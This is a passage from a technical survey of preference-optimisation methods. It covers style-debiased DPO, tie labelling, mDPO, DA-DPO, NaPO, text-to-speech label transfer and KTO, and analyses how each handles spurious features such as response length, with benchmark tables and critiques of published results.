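Style-debiased DPO scored 1.85 points higher than SamPO, but the comparison uses a single seed, and the scores of style-debiased DPO's best checkpoints had a standard deviation of 1.75 across three seeds. The result therefore does not establish which method is better on this benchmark. The difference in outputs was much clearer. Although SamPO equalises the token counts in the loss, the model's answers shrank to the word "Answer" and a letter after SamPO training, while after style-debiased DPO they ran to about 200 words and included the recalled evidence.

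The second benchmark, AToKE, consists of questions about facts that changed over time, and 85% of its preference pairs differed only in style. Overall accuracy was 88.5% before preference training, 73.8% after DPO and 98.2% after style-debiased DPO. The ranking was the same for two other base models. These results come from one seed, but a 24-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The case is also extreme, because most of the responses that DPO makes less likely are correct. Debiasing would help less on a dataset where most pairs really differ in quality.

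### Who decides that two responses are equal

Tie training and style-debiased DPO both depend on someone recognising that two responses are equally good. Correction can still be necessary when annotators judge quality that well, because a model can learn a preference for length even from perfectly labelled pairs, as the earlier analysis showed.

Proponents of tie training concede that it does not help find equally good responses, but reply that the judgement is often already available. Annotators can mark two responses as about equally good, and developers tend to discard such pairs. Chen and colleagues report that the Llama 3 developers dropped pairs with similar responses and that the Qwen2 developers kept only the most and least preferred response to each prompt. Developers can also create ties by telling a model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then checking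 that it succeeded. Such edits can vary features that nobody has listed, and training on them reduces reliance on those features too. For a known feature, Moya and colleagues suggest editing that feature directly.

Instead of labelling a near-tie at random, an annotator could look harder and decide which response is slightly better, which would give the label some information about quality. Proponents of random labels reply that a preference for longer responses is most likely to decide judgements this close, and that a random label cannot reflect the annotator's preferences. Little information is lost, because the model learns little from a slight difference in quality.

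A developer could also collect pairs in which the better response is the shorter one. These correct a length bias faster than randomly labelled ties, each of which has at most half the effect of such a pair. But the developer has to name the feature in advance, and with enough of these pairs the model starts to prefer short answers, whereas ties stop changing the model once it has no preference about length.

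Labeling ties at random protects against a judge's bias in choosing winners, but not against its bias in deciding which pairs are ties. Suppose the judge is biased toward length, so that it calls a pair tied when one response is one unit longer and 0.3 units less accurate than the other. In the two-feature example, adding as many of these false ties as there are ordinary pairs gives length a weight of 0.174, compared with 0.102 with the same number of true ties and 0.208 with no ties. Adding more false ties would eventually bring the length weight to 0.3 times the accuracy weight, which matches the judge's own trade-off. Developers should therefore fact-check a sample of the ties to see whether the longer response is regularly the less accurate one.

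## Image, speech and text pairs

Even if every preference label is correct, a model may not learn to use all of its inputs. In an image-and-text dataset, the label may depend on a photograph, but DPO rewards the model for predicting the label even if it uses only the text. A related problem arises when a developer trains a model that speaks on labels collected for written responses.

### How DPO lowers its loss without the image

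Let $v$ be the image and $x$ the question. Each implicit reward splits into two parts: its average over all images, $a(x,y)$, and a remainder, $b(v,x,y)$, which depends on the particular image. The DPO margin is then

$$m = \big[a(x,y_w) - a(x,y_l)\big] + \big[b(v,x,y_w) - b(v,x,y_l)\big].$$

The loss depends only on the sum. In the earlier kitchen example with the coffee-drinking cup, the model can raise the first bracket to 2 just by making absurd sentences less probable. The pair's weight then falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so the pair does little to make the model learn from the photograph.

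An absurd answer is worse than a plausible one, so plausibility is not a spurious feature in these pairs. Relying on plausibility does harm later, when a plausible answer contradicts the picture. More pairs of the same kind do not help. Wang and colleagues found that DPO's score on MMHalBench did not improve as they added data.

### Comparing images instead of responses

Several methods add a second kind of pair, in which the response stays the same and the image changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, give the common form of the loss, where $v_w$ is the matching image and $v_l$ an altered or unrelated one:

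$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{img}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v_w,x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v_l,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v_l,x)}\Big).$$

The text part $a(x,y_w)$ appears in both terms and cancels. A model that ignores images therefore has a margin of zero on every such pair and a loss of 0.693 that it cannot reduce.

This loss makes the model respond to the image, but not necessarily to what the image shows. If every $v_l$ is a crop, the model can learn to recognise crops and give detailed answers a lower probability whenever it sees one. Cropping would then be a spurious feature, much like a generator's habits in text. An altered image may also still support the response. For example, if the question is about a cup and the crop contains the cup, neither image should be preferred.

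mDPO, by Wang and colleagues, uses a random crop of less than 20% of the original as the rejected image. It adds the image loss to ordinary DPO, along with an anchor term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v_w,x)} - \delta\Big), \qquad \delta = 0.$$

The anchor addresses a side effect of DPO. Because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, training can make the chosen response less probable as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The anchor always favors a higher reward for the chosen response but doesn't guarantee a positive one, although the paper describes it as forcing the reward to be positive. It acts like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a weight that falls as the reward grows: 0.73 at a reward of −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.27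 at 1.

The table shows the effect of each part on Bunny-v1.0-3B. The last column gives the percentage of responses that mention an object missing from the picture, measured on another benchmark, Object HalBench.

| Training | MMHalBench score | Responses with invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image pairs | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| mDPO, small crop as rejected image | 2.96 | 27.0 |
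| mDPO, random image as rejected image | 2.81 | 40.7 |

Using the image pairs and the anchor together raises the MMHalBench score by 0.68, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. This may be because, without the anchor, the model can lower the image loss by making the response less probable under both the original image and the crop, as long as the probability falls further under the crop. Random images worked less well than crops, and Wang and colleagues suggest that they are too easy to tell apart from the original.

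About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHalBench comes from one of the eight question types, in which the question makes a false claim about the picture. The score on these questions was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. This is good evidence that mDPO makes the model check the text against the image. But the model may invent fewer objects partly because it mentions fewer objects overall. On a third benchmark, AMBER, the share of real objects it mentioned fell from 74.1% with DPO to 67.4% with mDPO. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the MMHalBench gain was smaller, from 2.14 with DPO to 2.39 with mDPO.

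While testing a rival method, Li and colleagues reran mDPO and found that it did worse than plain DPO. They trained three models on RLHF-V, a dataset of more than 5,000 pairs with human feedback, and averaged the relative change over nine metrics.

| Model | DPO | mDPO | Three selected rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | +21.1% | +0.2% | +30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +3.9% | −1.2% | +5.4% |
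| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +13.1% | +10.5% | +19.9% |

The averages exaggerate DPO's lead on LLaVA. More than 40% of DPO's 21.1% average gain comes from a single accuracy score that rose from 12.3% to 22.6%. Without that score, DPO still leads, with an average change of about 13%, compared with about −1% for mDPO.

The rerun may also have put mDPO at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues describe its rejected image as a single diffusion-generated image, but the original paper got its best results with a crop. They also trained mDPO with $\beta = 0.1$, where their own method did poorly.

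Their method, in the last column, ranks the matching image above three others at once. A separate model selects those three to differ from the original in several ways. With three random images instead, the averages were 22.2%, −0.4% and 8.6%. How a developer chooses the rejected images therefore matters a good deal, and researchers who claim that image pairs help should specify how they made the pairs.

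### Weighting pairs by difficulty

In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) keep ordinary response pairs but change how much each one counts. They argue that multimodal models overfit to pairs in which the rejected response is obviously wrong. They estimate how easy each pair is by how much better the chosen response matches the image according to CLIP, a model that scores the similarity of images and text, and by how much more probable the chosen response is under the reference policy.

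They convert each gap to a scale from 0 to 1, take an average weighted by how often each score picks the chosen response, and add 1. The result, $\hat\beta$, runs from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\hat\beta m)$.

The gradient weight of a pair is then $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta m)$. At the first step this is 1 for the easiest pairs and 0.5 for the hardest, so DA-DPO starts by emphasising easy pairs, the opposite of its stated aim. The weight of the easiest pairs falls below that of the hardest once both have a margin of about 0.88. DA-DPO therefore learns the easy pairs quickly and then gives them little weight.

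In tests on held-out pairs, Qiu and colleagues found a smaller reward gap between easy and hard pairs than with DPO. They also report fewer hallucinations and better results on general benchmarks. But neither difficulty score measures whether the label can be predicted from the text alone. The method can limit how much such pairs influence the model, but the model can still learn to fit them without using the image, which an image-preference loss prevents.

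### NaPO: rejected responses made by masking

NaPO (noise-aware preference optimisation) works on the responses. Zhang and colleagues asked what a model would say if it could see only one of its inputs, and used those answers as rejected responses. They started from RLAIF-V, an existing image-and-text preference dataset, and had LLaVA-v1.5-7B write two more responses to each prompt:

- a language-biased response, written with the image masked, so that the model has to rely on the question and its prior knowledge;
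- a vision-biased response, written with the text masked, so that the model tends to describe the picture whatever the question was.

Each prompt keeps its original chosen response and now has three rejected responses, the original one and two new ones. The enlarged dataset is called RLAIF-V-Bias.

In the earlier polar bear example, a model with the image masked will probably answer that the bear is brown. Training against that answer lowers the probability of what a model relying on text would output. If the picture shows a brown bear, the masked model gives the same answer and is correct, but the label still marks the answer as rejected.

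Zhang and colleagues use "noise" to mean constructed negatives that are not in fact biased, and this is the noise NaPO is meant to withstand. Both responses in such a pair may be correct, so the pair often resembles a tie with a fixed label more than a pair with a reversed label. As with other ties, a label that always favours the same source teaches the model that source's style. Resistance to this noise is weak evidence of how NaPO would cope with careless annotators, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it can handle noise in other machine-written data.

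### The NaPO loss

For the two constructed kinds of pair, NaPO replaces the DPO loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NaPO}} = \frac{1-\sigma(m)^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the DPO loss. At $q = 1$ it is $1-\sigma(m)$, the symmetric sigmoid loss used in ROPO. Zhang and colleagues call this loss mean absolute error. Intermediate values of $q$ balance the sigmoid loss's tolerance of random flips against DPO's faster learning.

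The gradient weight of a pair is $\sigma(m)^q\,\sigma(-m)$, which is the DPO weight multiplied by $\sigma(m)^q$. It peaks at a margin of $\log q$. At $q = 0.5$, for example, the weight keeps growing as the model's ranking of the pair starts to contradict the label, but it shrinks once the margin falls below −0.69. The table gives the weights relative to their value at the start of training.

| $q$ | Margin of 2 | Margin of −2 |
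|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 1 (mean absolute error) | 0.42 | 0.42 |

NaPO sets $q$ during training. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a small margin suggests a constructed response as good as the chosen one, so the loss should be more cautious there:

$$q = 1-\sigma(\alpha\psi).$$

Here $\psi$ is the reward margin and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. Every margin starts at zero, so $q$ starts at 0.5. As the margins grow, $q$ falls towards the value that gives DPO.

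To keep training stable, the method averages $\psi$ over the batch, so all pairs of one kind in a batch share the same $q$. Only the factor $\sigma(m)^q$ singles out individual bad pairs. The adjustment to $q$ can also be small. For vision-biased pairs, $\alpha$ is 0.01, so a batch-average margin of 10 lowers $q$ only from 0.50 to 0.475.

Zhang and colleagues based the rule on 100 randomly selected examples that they labelled by hand as biased or not. The margin averaged over tokens better separated biased from unbiased examples for language bias, while the summed margin did so for vision bias, so they use a different version of $\psi$ for each.

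Length explains the difference. A caption written without seeing the prompt is a reasonable answer when the prompt asks for a description, and it is usually shorter than the chosen answer. If the prompt asks a specific question, the caption is irrelevant and much longer than the chosen answer. A length-sensitive margin therefore helps identify bad pairs in this dataset, but it might not in one with a different mix of prompts.

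A final step weights the three kinds of pair, with DPO as the loss for the original ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) + \gamma_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NaPO}}(y_w,y_{\text{language}}) + \gamma_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NaPO}}(y_w,y_{\text{vision}}).$$

Each $\gamma$ is that kind's share of the total summed margin. The kind of pair that the model already separates best counts most.

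### A fixed q rescales the solution

The small-margin equilibrium equation shows what the loss can do about a spurious feature if $q$ stays fixed. The derivation is not in the paper. Near a margin of zero, the slope and curvature of the NaPO loss are

$$w = \frac{2^{-q}}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{2^{-q}(1-q)}{4}.$$

Substituting them into $\Sigma\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{w}{c\beta}\mu$ gives

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{1}{1-q}\cdot\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

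This is the DPO solution multiplied by $1/(1-q)$. In the two-feature example, $q = 0.5$ raises the weight on accuracy from 0.458 to 0.917 and the weight on length from 0.208 to 0.417. Their ratio is unchanged, so the model would rank responses as before. As with DPO, margins this large make the sizes of the weights unreliable, but their ratio remains reliable if the feature differences follow a normal distribution.

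In the earlier example, where the longer response won 80 of 100 pairs, a model that has learned only length settles at a margin of exactly $\log 4/(1-q)$ under NaPO. At $q = 0.5$ this is 2.77, the same as for Dr. DPO at $\beta' = 2$, because for a fixed $q$ both methods maximise the average of $\sigma(m)^q$, with $\beta' = 1/q$. NaPO can therefore reinforce a shortcut in the same way as Dr. DPO.

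The direction can change because the masked responses supply new comparisons, which change $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. The weights $\gamma$ and the different values of $q$ can also change it, because they determine how much each kind of comparison counts.

### Results on VLind-Bench

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on VLind-Bench, which measures how much a model relies on prior knowledge when the image calls for a different answer. They report two of its scores, commonsense bias and language prior, and higher is better on both despite the names. All the rows below use LLaVA-v1.5-7B as the base model.

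| Training | Commonsense bias | Language prior | Responses with invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6 |
| DPO, original data | 39.4 | 25.4 | 32.0 |
| mDPO, original data | 0.3 | 0.4 | 35.3 |
| NaPO, original data | 48.3 | 22.3 | 26.7 |
| DPO in place of NaPO, new data | 43.4 | 32.2 | 29.0 |
| Full method without the weights $\gamma$ | 50.0 | 38.2 | 27.7 |
| Full method | 58.9 | 44.0 | 25.7 |

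The full method beat DPO on the original data by 19.5 and 18.6 points. Switching to the new data while keeping DPO added 4.0 and 6.8 points, and replacing DPO with NaPO on the constructed pairs added the other 15.5 and 11.8. The extra data is not the main reason for the gain, since the scores were still 51.3 and 40.9 when Zhang and colleagues used only one kind of pair in each batch to match the size of the original dataset.

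The loss makes a large contribution, larger than the small-margin equation would suggest. NaPO may help by changing the balance between the three kinds of pair, or by ignoring constructed negatives that were good answers. But on the original data it raised the commonsense-bias score and lowered the language-prior score. With only the language-biased pairs added, DPO did better on commonsense bias (44.7 against 40.4) and NaPO did better on language prior (36.4 against 29.9).

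The untrained model's scores of exactly zero on both measures may come from a uniform failure, such as giving the same answer to every question. In that case, part of every gain could come from learning to answer in the required form. mDPO's near-zero scores could have the same cause, since it scored slightly higher than DPO on MMHalBench in the same experiments (3.28 against 3.23).

Two tables in the paper also give different language-prior scores for the run that adds only vision-biased pairs, 31.4 in one and 41.4 in the other, although the other three scores are identical. One is probably a misprint, and the conclusions depend on which. If 31.4 is correct, the summed margin that Zhang and colleagues recommend for vision-biased pairs beats the averaged one by only 1.9 points on this score. If 41.4 is correct, it wins by 11.9 points, but vision-biased pairs also do better than language-biased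 ones on language priors (41.4 against 36.4), contrary to the paper's claim that language-biased pairs suit that problem best.

The weighting is also fragile. When Zhang and colleagues applied NaPO to all three kinds of pair and kept the weights $\gamma$, the scores fell to 21.9 and 21.1. With equal weights they were 54.0 and 47.8, and the 47.8 is higher than the recommended method's score. A developer who adopts NaPO should therefore also run it with equal weights.

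Gains on the larger LLaVA-v1.5-13B were much smaller.

| Training, 13B model | Commonsense bias | Language prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 20.9 |
| DPO, original data | 37.1 | 21.2 |
| mDPO, original data | 32.8 | 16.9 |
| Full method, new data | 42.1 | 25.1 |

On the 13B model, the lead over DPO is 5.0 and 3.9 points, about a quarter of the lead on the 7B model. The 13B model trained for one epoch instead of four. Its rejected responses also came from the 7B model, so they reflect how the smaller model responds without visual information, which may differ from how the larger model would. On MMHalBench, mDPO did better than the full method at this size, scoring 3.72 against 3.55.

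### The same text as an image

Some systems receive written evidence either as text or as an image of the text, such as a scanned page. The content is the same, so the form should not affect the answer.

*Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) creates preference pairs by having the model answer once from a text and once from an image of the same text, then labelling the first answer as chosen. The method needs no annotator, and the paper describes the resulting signal as inherently clean. This is true only when reading the image makes the answer worse. When both answers are equally good, the label still always favours the one from the text, so any difference in style between them becomes a spurious feature.

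Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested whether preference training can make a model treat the two forms alike. They first identified questions that a model answered the same way five times without any evidence. They then showed it two passages that contradicted both its answer and each other, one as text and one as a rendered image. A passage counted as followed only if three responses in a row agreed with it. If $F_I$ and $F_T$ are the rates at which the model followed the image and the text, the gap is

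$$G = 100\cdot\frac{F_I - F_T}{F_I + F_T}.$$

A gap of 100 means that the model followed only the image, and −100 that it followed only the text.

For the DPO test, they built 1,834 pairs from NQ-Swap, a dataset of passages in which a wrong answer replaces the correct one. Each prompt contained a question and an image of the altered passage. The chosen response was the correct answer, and the rejected response was the wrong one in the image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for one epoch and tested it on a different dataset, ConflictQA, with the passages in both orders.

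| Order of the passages | Gap before DPO | Gap after DPO | Image's share before | Image's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, then image | 68.47 | 65.57 | 84% | 83% |
| Image, then text | −68.89 | −88.08 | 16% | 6% |

The last two columns restate the gaps as the share of cases in which the model followed the image, out of those in which it followed either passage. Before training, the model mostly followed whichever passage came last, and its preferences in the two orders nearly cancelled out. DPO hardly reduced the model's reliance on the image when the image came last, but it made the model favour the text even more when the text came last.

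The training pairs may explain this, because the image contained the wrong answer in every one. The model could therefore predict the label by rejecting the image's answer, without judging which source was right. The data also never varied the order of two conflicting passages, even though order influenced the model's choice most. Including pairs in which the image is right and the text is wrong, in both orders, would remove that shortcut, but Lee and colleagues did not test such a dataset.

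The small improvement in the first row may not be real. Elsewhere in the paper, the same untrained model has a gap of 73.82 in that order, and the difference between its two measurements is larger than the change after DPO. Lee and colleagues warn that changing the inference software can shift the results slightly. The test set for this model also contains only 135 distinct pairs of passages, each used twice per order. The 19-point drop in the second row is harder to attribute to such variation.

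Supervised fine-tuning on a related dataset reduced the gap more, from 73.82 to 52.04 with the image last and from −68.97 to −67.07 with the text last. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the fine-tuning data also included 786 examples in which an image contradicted a claim, and the learning rate was twice as high.

### Labels moved from text to speech

Many developers of speech models take a text preference dataset, convert both responses to audio with a speech synthesiser, and keep the labels. This assumes that people who hear two responses prefer the same one as people who read them.

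Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested the assumption on 100 prompts from PRISM, a dataset of real conversations with language models. They had a synthesiser read both responses to each prompt in a neutral voice. They recruited 106 people in the United States and assigned each to read or listen. After attention checks, 94 remained. Each participant rated the responses to 20 prompts on a hidden scale from 1 to 100, one response after the other, and then named a winner or a tie. Every response received 8 to 10 ratings as text and 8 to 10 as speech.

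Readers' and listeners' average ratings favoured the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Agreement was higher on prompts where the preference was strong.

Because ratings from small panels are noisy, two panels would sometimes disagree even if their tastes were identical. The reliability of the averaged ratings was 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, where 1 is perfect. If the difference between two responses were as reliable as the ratings, and normally distributed, panels with identical tastes would agree on about 78% of prompts. At a reliability of 0.5, they would still agree on 67%. These estimates are not in the paper. With 100 prompts, the uncertainty around the observed 53% agreement runs from about 43% to 63%, which is below both estimates, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the result.

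Readers and listeners disagreed more often on prompts that needed the previous turn of the conversation. They chose different winners on 68% of these 40 prompts, compared with 35% of the prompts that made sense on their own, which is close to what noise might produce. In the main experiment the listeners still read the conversation history as text, so switching from reading to listening may have affected how they judged a response that depended on that history.

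Listening also weakened the length bias. Longer responses received higher ratings in both forms, but the same increase in length raised readers' ratings by 4.92 points and listeners' by 3.52. The difference is only just significant ($p = 0.045$). In smaller follow-up experiments, the effect of length varied with the voice, and it nearly disappeared when participants also heard the conversation history. Listeners cannot skim or see at a glance how long a response is, which may be why length affected their ratings less.

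Both groups rated the second response higher, by 2.6 points in the audio group, and the effect did not differ significantly between them. This recency effect therefore comes from presenting the responses one after the other, not from sound. Audio data is more prone to it because listeners cannot hear two responses at once, whereas text annotators usually see them side by side. If the order is random, the effect adds errors that are unrelated to the response's author or length, although they will be most common on close calls. If one model's response always comes second, the effect systematically favours that model.

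Listeners also named a winner on smaller differences than readers did: the average gap between the two ratings was 28 points for listeners and 42 for readers. A developer who turns ratings into pairs using a cutoff tuned on text would discard many real audio preferences as ties.

### What this means for speech models

Text labels may favour responses that listeners would not choose and may reward length more than listeners do, and a speech model trained on those labels can inherit both faults. Broukhim and colleagues cite Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), who found that listeners penalise wordiness more than readers do. But the best speech-adapted model in that work gave longer answers than the baseline and listeners still preferred it, so shortening every answer is not the right correction.

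The losses designed for random flips would not solve this, because the 47 disagreements cluster on certain prompts and so are not random with respect to content. Even if they were random errors, robust DPO would need about 280 times as many pairs as training on clean labels. A text label can also accurately record what readers prefer, in which case the loss has no error to correct.

Collecting some audio labels addresses the problem directly. The results suggest starting with prompts that depend on earlier turns and with pairs whose text ratings were close. A single listener's rating is not very reliable (0.31), and Broukhim and colleagues estimate that moderate reliability takes three or four raters per response and good reliability about nine. Language model ratings can help identify which pairs need more raters, because human raters tended to agree with one another when a model rated two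 responses far apart.

Broukhim and colleagues did not train a model on either set of labels, so their study doesn't show how much worse a speech model becomes when trained on text preferences, or whether the weaker length bias of audio labels persists after DPO training. They speculate that audio labels might help correct a reward model trained on text. The results are also limited to synthesised speech, harmless topics and English-speaking participants in the United States. The most expressive synthetic voice moved listeners' thresholds closer to readers', so recordings of natural speech could give different results.

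## Testing a claim of robustness

Testing a claim of robustness requires specifying the bias first. A method that withstands careless labelling may still train a model to prefer long answers, and an ordinary benchmark would not reveal that preference.

### A procedure in five steps

1. Name the bias and decide how to measure it, for example as the difference in tokens between the two responses.
2. Build training sets that differ only in the strength of the bias. For length, the longer response could be the better one in 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% of the pairs. The number of pairs, the mix of prompts and the accuracy of the labels stay the same.
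3. Train the new method and plain DPO on every set, and give both the same number of tuning trials.
4. Evaluate each model on a matched test set with the same bias as the training data, a balanced set in which the feature carries no information, and a reversed set.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and compare the difference between methods with the spread between runs.

The 50% training set separates robustness from general improvement. Suppose a method beats DPO on the reversed test set by 6 points after training at 80% and by 5 points after training at 50%. Only 1 of the 6 points is due to resistance to the bias.

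Selecting pairs by length keeps every label correct. Replacing the generators is closer to how bias arises in practice, but it can also change the quality gap, as it may have done in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

### What the three test sets show

Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of the training pairs. A model that always picks the longer answer is right on 80% of matched test pairs, 50% of balanced ones and 20% of reversed ones. The table compares this model with two others. One judges quality correctly 75% of the time, whatever the length. The other, a mixed model, picks the longer answer on a random half of the pairs and judges quality on the rest.

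| Model | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Mixed | 77.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Quality only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The three models rank in the wrong order on the matched set, so a developer who tunes on held-out pairs from the training source would pick the model that has learned only length.

One large test set can replace all three if the experimenter splits it. Let $A_{\text{agree}}$ be the accuracy on pairs in which the feature points to the better response, and $A_{\text{conflict}}$ the accuracy on pairs in which it points to the worse one. If a share $s$ of the pairs agree, the accuracy is

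$$A(s) = s\,A_{\text{agree}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{conflict}}.$$

The length-only model scores 100% on one group and 0% on the other, while the mixed model scores 87.5% and 37.5%. The gap between the groups directly measures how much a model relies on length. With 1,000 pairs in each group, the gap's standard error is at most 2.2 points.

The formula assumes that pairs within each group are equally hard in every test set. This assumption failed in the hotel experiment with ties, where the model with informative ties did better on reversed pairs than on pairs without correlation. The two groups should also be equally hard apart from the feature. If short answers win mostly on easy prompts, the gap will understate the bias.

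These accuracies measure how well a model ranks responses it did not generate. The model's own answers need a separate check, which should record at least their length and, where possible, whether they are correct.

### The KTO loss

The main published comparison of objectives under planted biases includes Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on single responses labelled good or bad rather than on pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *KTO*. The name refers to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

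Let $r$ be the implicit reward of a response and $z$ the reference point. In the default version, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma(r-z) & \text{if the response is good,}\\ 1-\sigma(z-r) & \text{if it is bad,}\end{cases} \qquad z = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The method estimates $z$ from a small batch because sampling from the model would be slow. It matches each prompt with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. No gradient flows through $z$. Developers can also weight good and bad responses differently, which helps when one kind is scarce.

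Ethayarajh and colleagues use preference data by splitting each pair into a good example and a bad one. Unlike in DPO, the loss then depends on the two rewards separately. If the chosen response's probability falls, its part of the loss rises, even if the rejected response's probability falls further.

KTO weights an example's gradient by $\sigma(r-z)\,\sigma(z-r)$, the same curve as ROPO's but centred on the reference point $z$, so examples with rewards far from $z$ contribute little. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO therefore ignores many mislabelled examples, but concede that it may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. They recommend DPO for data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO otherwise.

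*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* supports its claim of robustness with a theorem about contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference policy made B more than 58 times as probable as A, the trained model still writes B more often. A KTO update always makes A more probable relative to B. But DPO also moves the odds towards A, so the theorem compares DPO's end point with the direction of KTO's updates.

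None of this protects against a spurious feature. KTO's first update moves in the same direction as DPO's, towards the average feature difference. As with ROPO's loss, the exceptions that could correct the bias gain no extra weight later in training. This argument is inferred from the formula, but it agrees with the sycophancy experiment by Blank and colleagues, in which KTO did no better than DPO.

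### Planted features in three kinds of task

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on data with known faults. They used three Llama 3 instruct models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and nine datasets. Each dataset came in two versions, with the fault in 10% or 90% of the examples. Training every combination produced 162 models.

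Six of the datasets have feature ambiguity, where correct responses share a superficial pattern that incorrect ones lack. The other three have distributional narrowness, where the correct responses come from a small part of the real range.

| Task | Superficial patterns | Narrow data | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | Chosen answer contains a set word, contains a date, or comes from the last 70% of the passage | Every chosen answer is "no answer" | GPT-4o mini |
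| School maths | Chosen solution contains "the", "number" or "in" | Every answer lies between 1 and 5 | Rule |
| Writing under constraints | Each sentence ends in a special word, combined with a word limit or with a forbidden word | Chosen responses use a vocabulary of three words | Rule |

Some of these faults required new prompts. For example, one training problem about baseball cards includes an instruction to divide the result by 20, which forces the answer into the range from 1 to 5. The tests used a wider range of examples than the training data.

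Supervised fine-tuning did best on the document questions. It often scored about 40–48% on tasks such as the planted word and the planted date, while DPO and KTO scored 30–34%. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that learning to reproduce a whole reference answer helps a model attend to the passage, while preference training may put too much weight on the tokens that differ between the two responses. On the dataset whose chosen answers were all "no answer", accuracy fell sharply when the level of bias in the training data rose from 10% to 90%.

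In maths, DPO and KTO were more accurate than supervised fine-tuning at both levels. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly as the fault became more common. With the restricted range of answers, accuracy fell modestly for the preference methods and sometimes rose for supervised fine-tuning.

No method did well on the constrained writing. Scores were very low on both datasets with a special final word, even at 10%, so they could not fall much further. Most combinations lost accuracy on the three-word vocabulary. Larger models may have been more robust overall, but Shuieh and colleagues call the evidence for this inconclusive.

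They conclude that no method is best everywhere. This is fair for accuracy, but the most accurate method did not always lose the least accuracy as contamination increased. Supervised fine-tuning was the most accurate on documents but also had the sharper drops there. A developer who expects heavy contamination should look at accuracy at 90% contamination, while a claim about robustness depends on how much accuracy changes as contamination increases.

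The two levels also differ less than they seem to. By the formula for a classifier that sees one feature, the pattern predicts the label with 95% accuracy at the high level and 55% at the low one. But as Shuieh and colleagues describe the superficial patterns, rejected responses never contain them at either level. No example contradicts the pattern, so even the 10% data teaches it, only more slowly. A third version of the data with no planted pattern would have shown how much damage the 10% level had already done.

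Stable accuracy in maths is also weak evidence that a model ignored the pattern, because a model can write the planted word "number" in every solution and still get the sum right. Counting how often the word appears in the outputs would show whether the model had learned to use it. Testing the model on pairs in which only the wrong solution contains the word would show whether the word affects its ranking. With one training run per combination, small differences may be due to chance.

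### Later comparisons of DPO variants

More recent comparisons cover many more objectives but do not deliberately add bias to the preference pairs. They are still useful because they show how much tuning, model size and chance can affect results.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with DPO and 19 other objectives, including conservative DPO and a distributionally robust one. The pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K problems, and Li ran each objective with five seeds. DPO averaged 49.8% on the GSM8K test. After correction for the number of comparisons, no alternative was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse.

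ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, scored 4.1 points above DPO, but with five seeds and the spread Li observed, it needed a lead of roughly six points to reach the corrected significance threshold. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not prove that the objectives are equivalent.

The ranking also depended on the size of the model:

| Objective | 1.5B | 7B |
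|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

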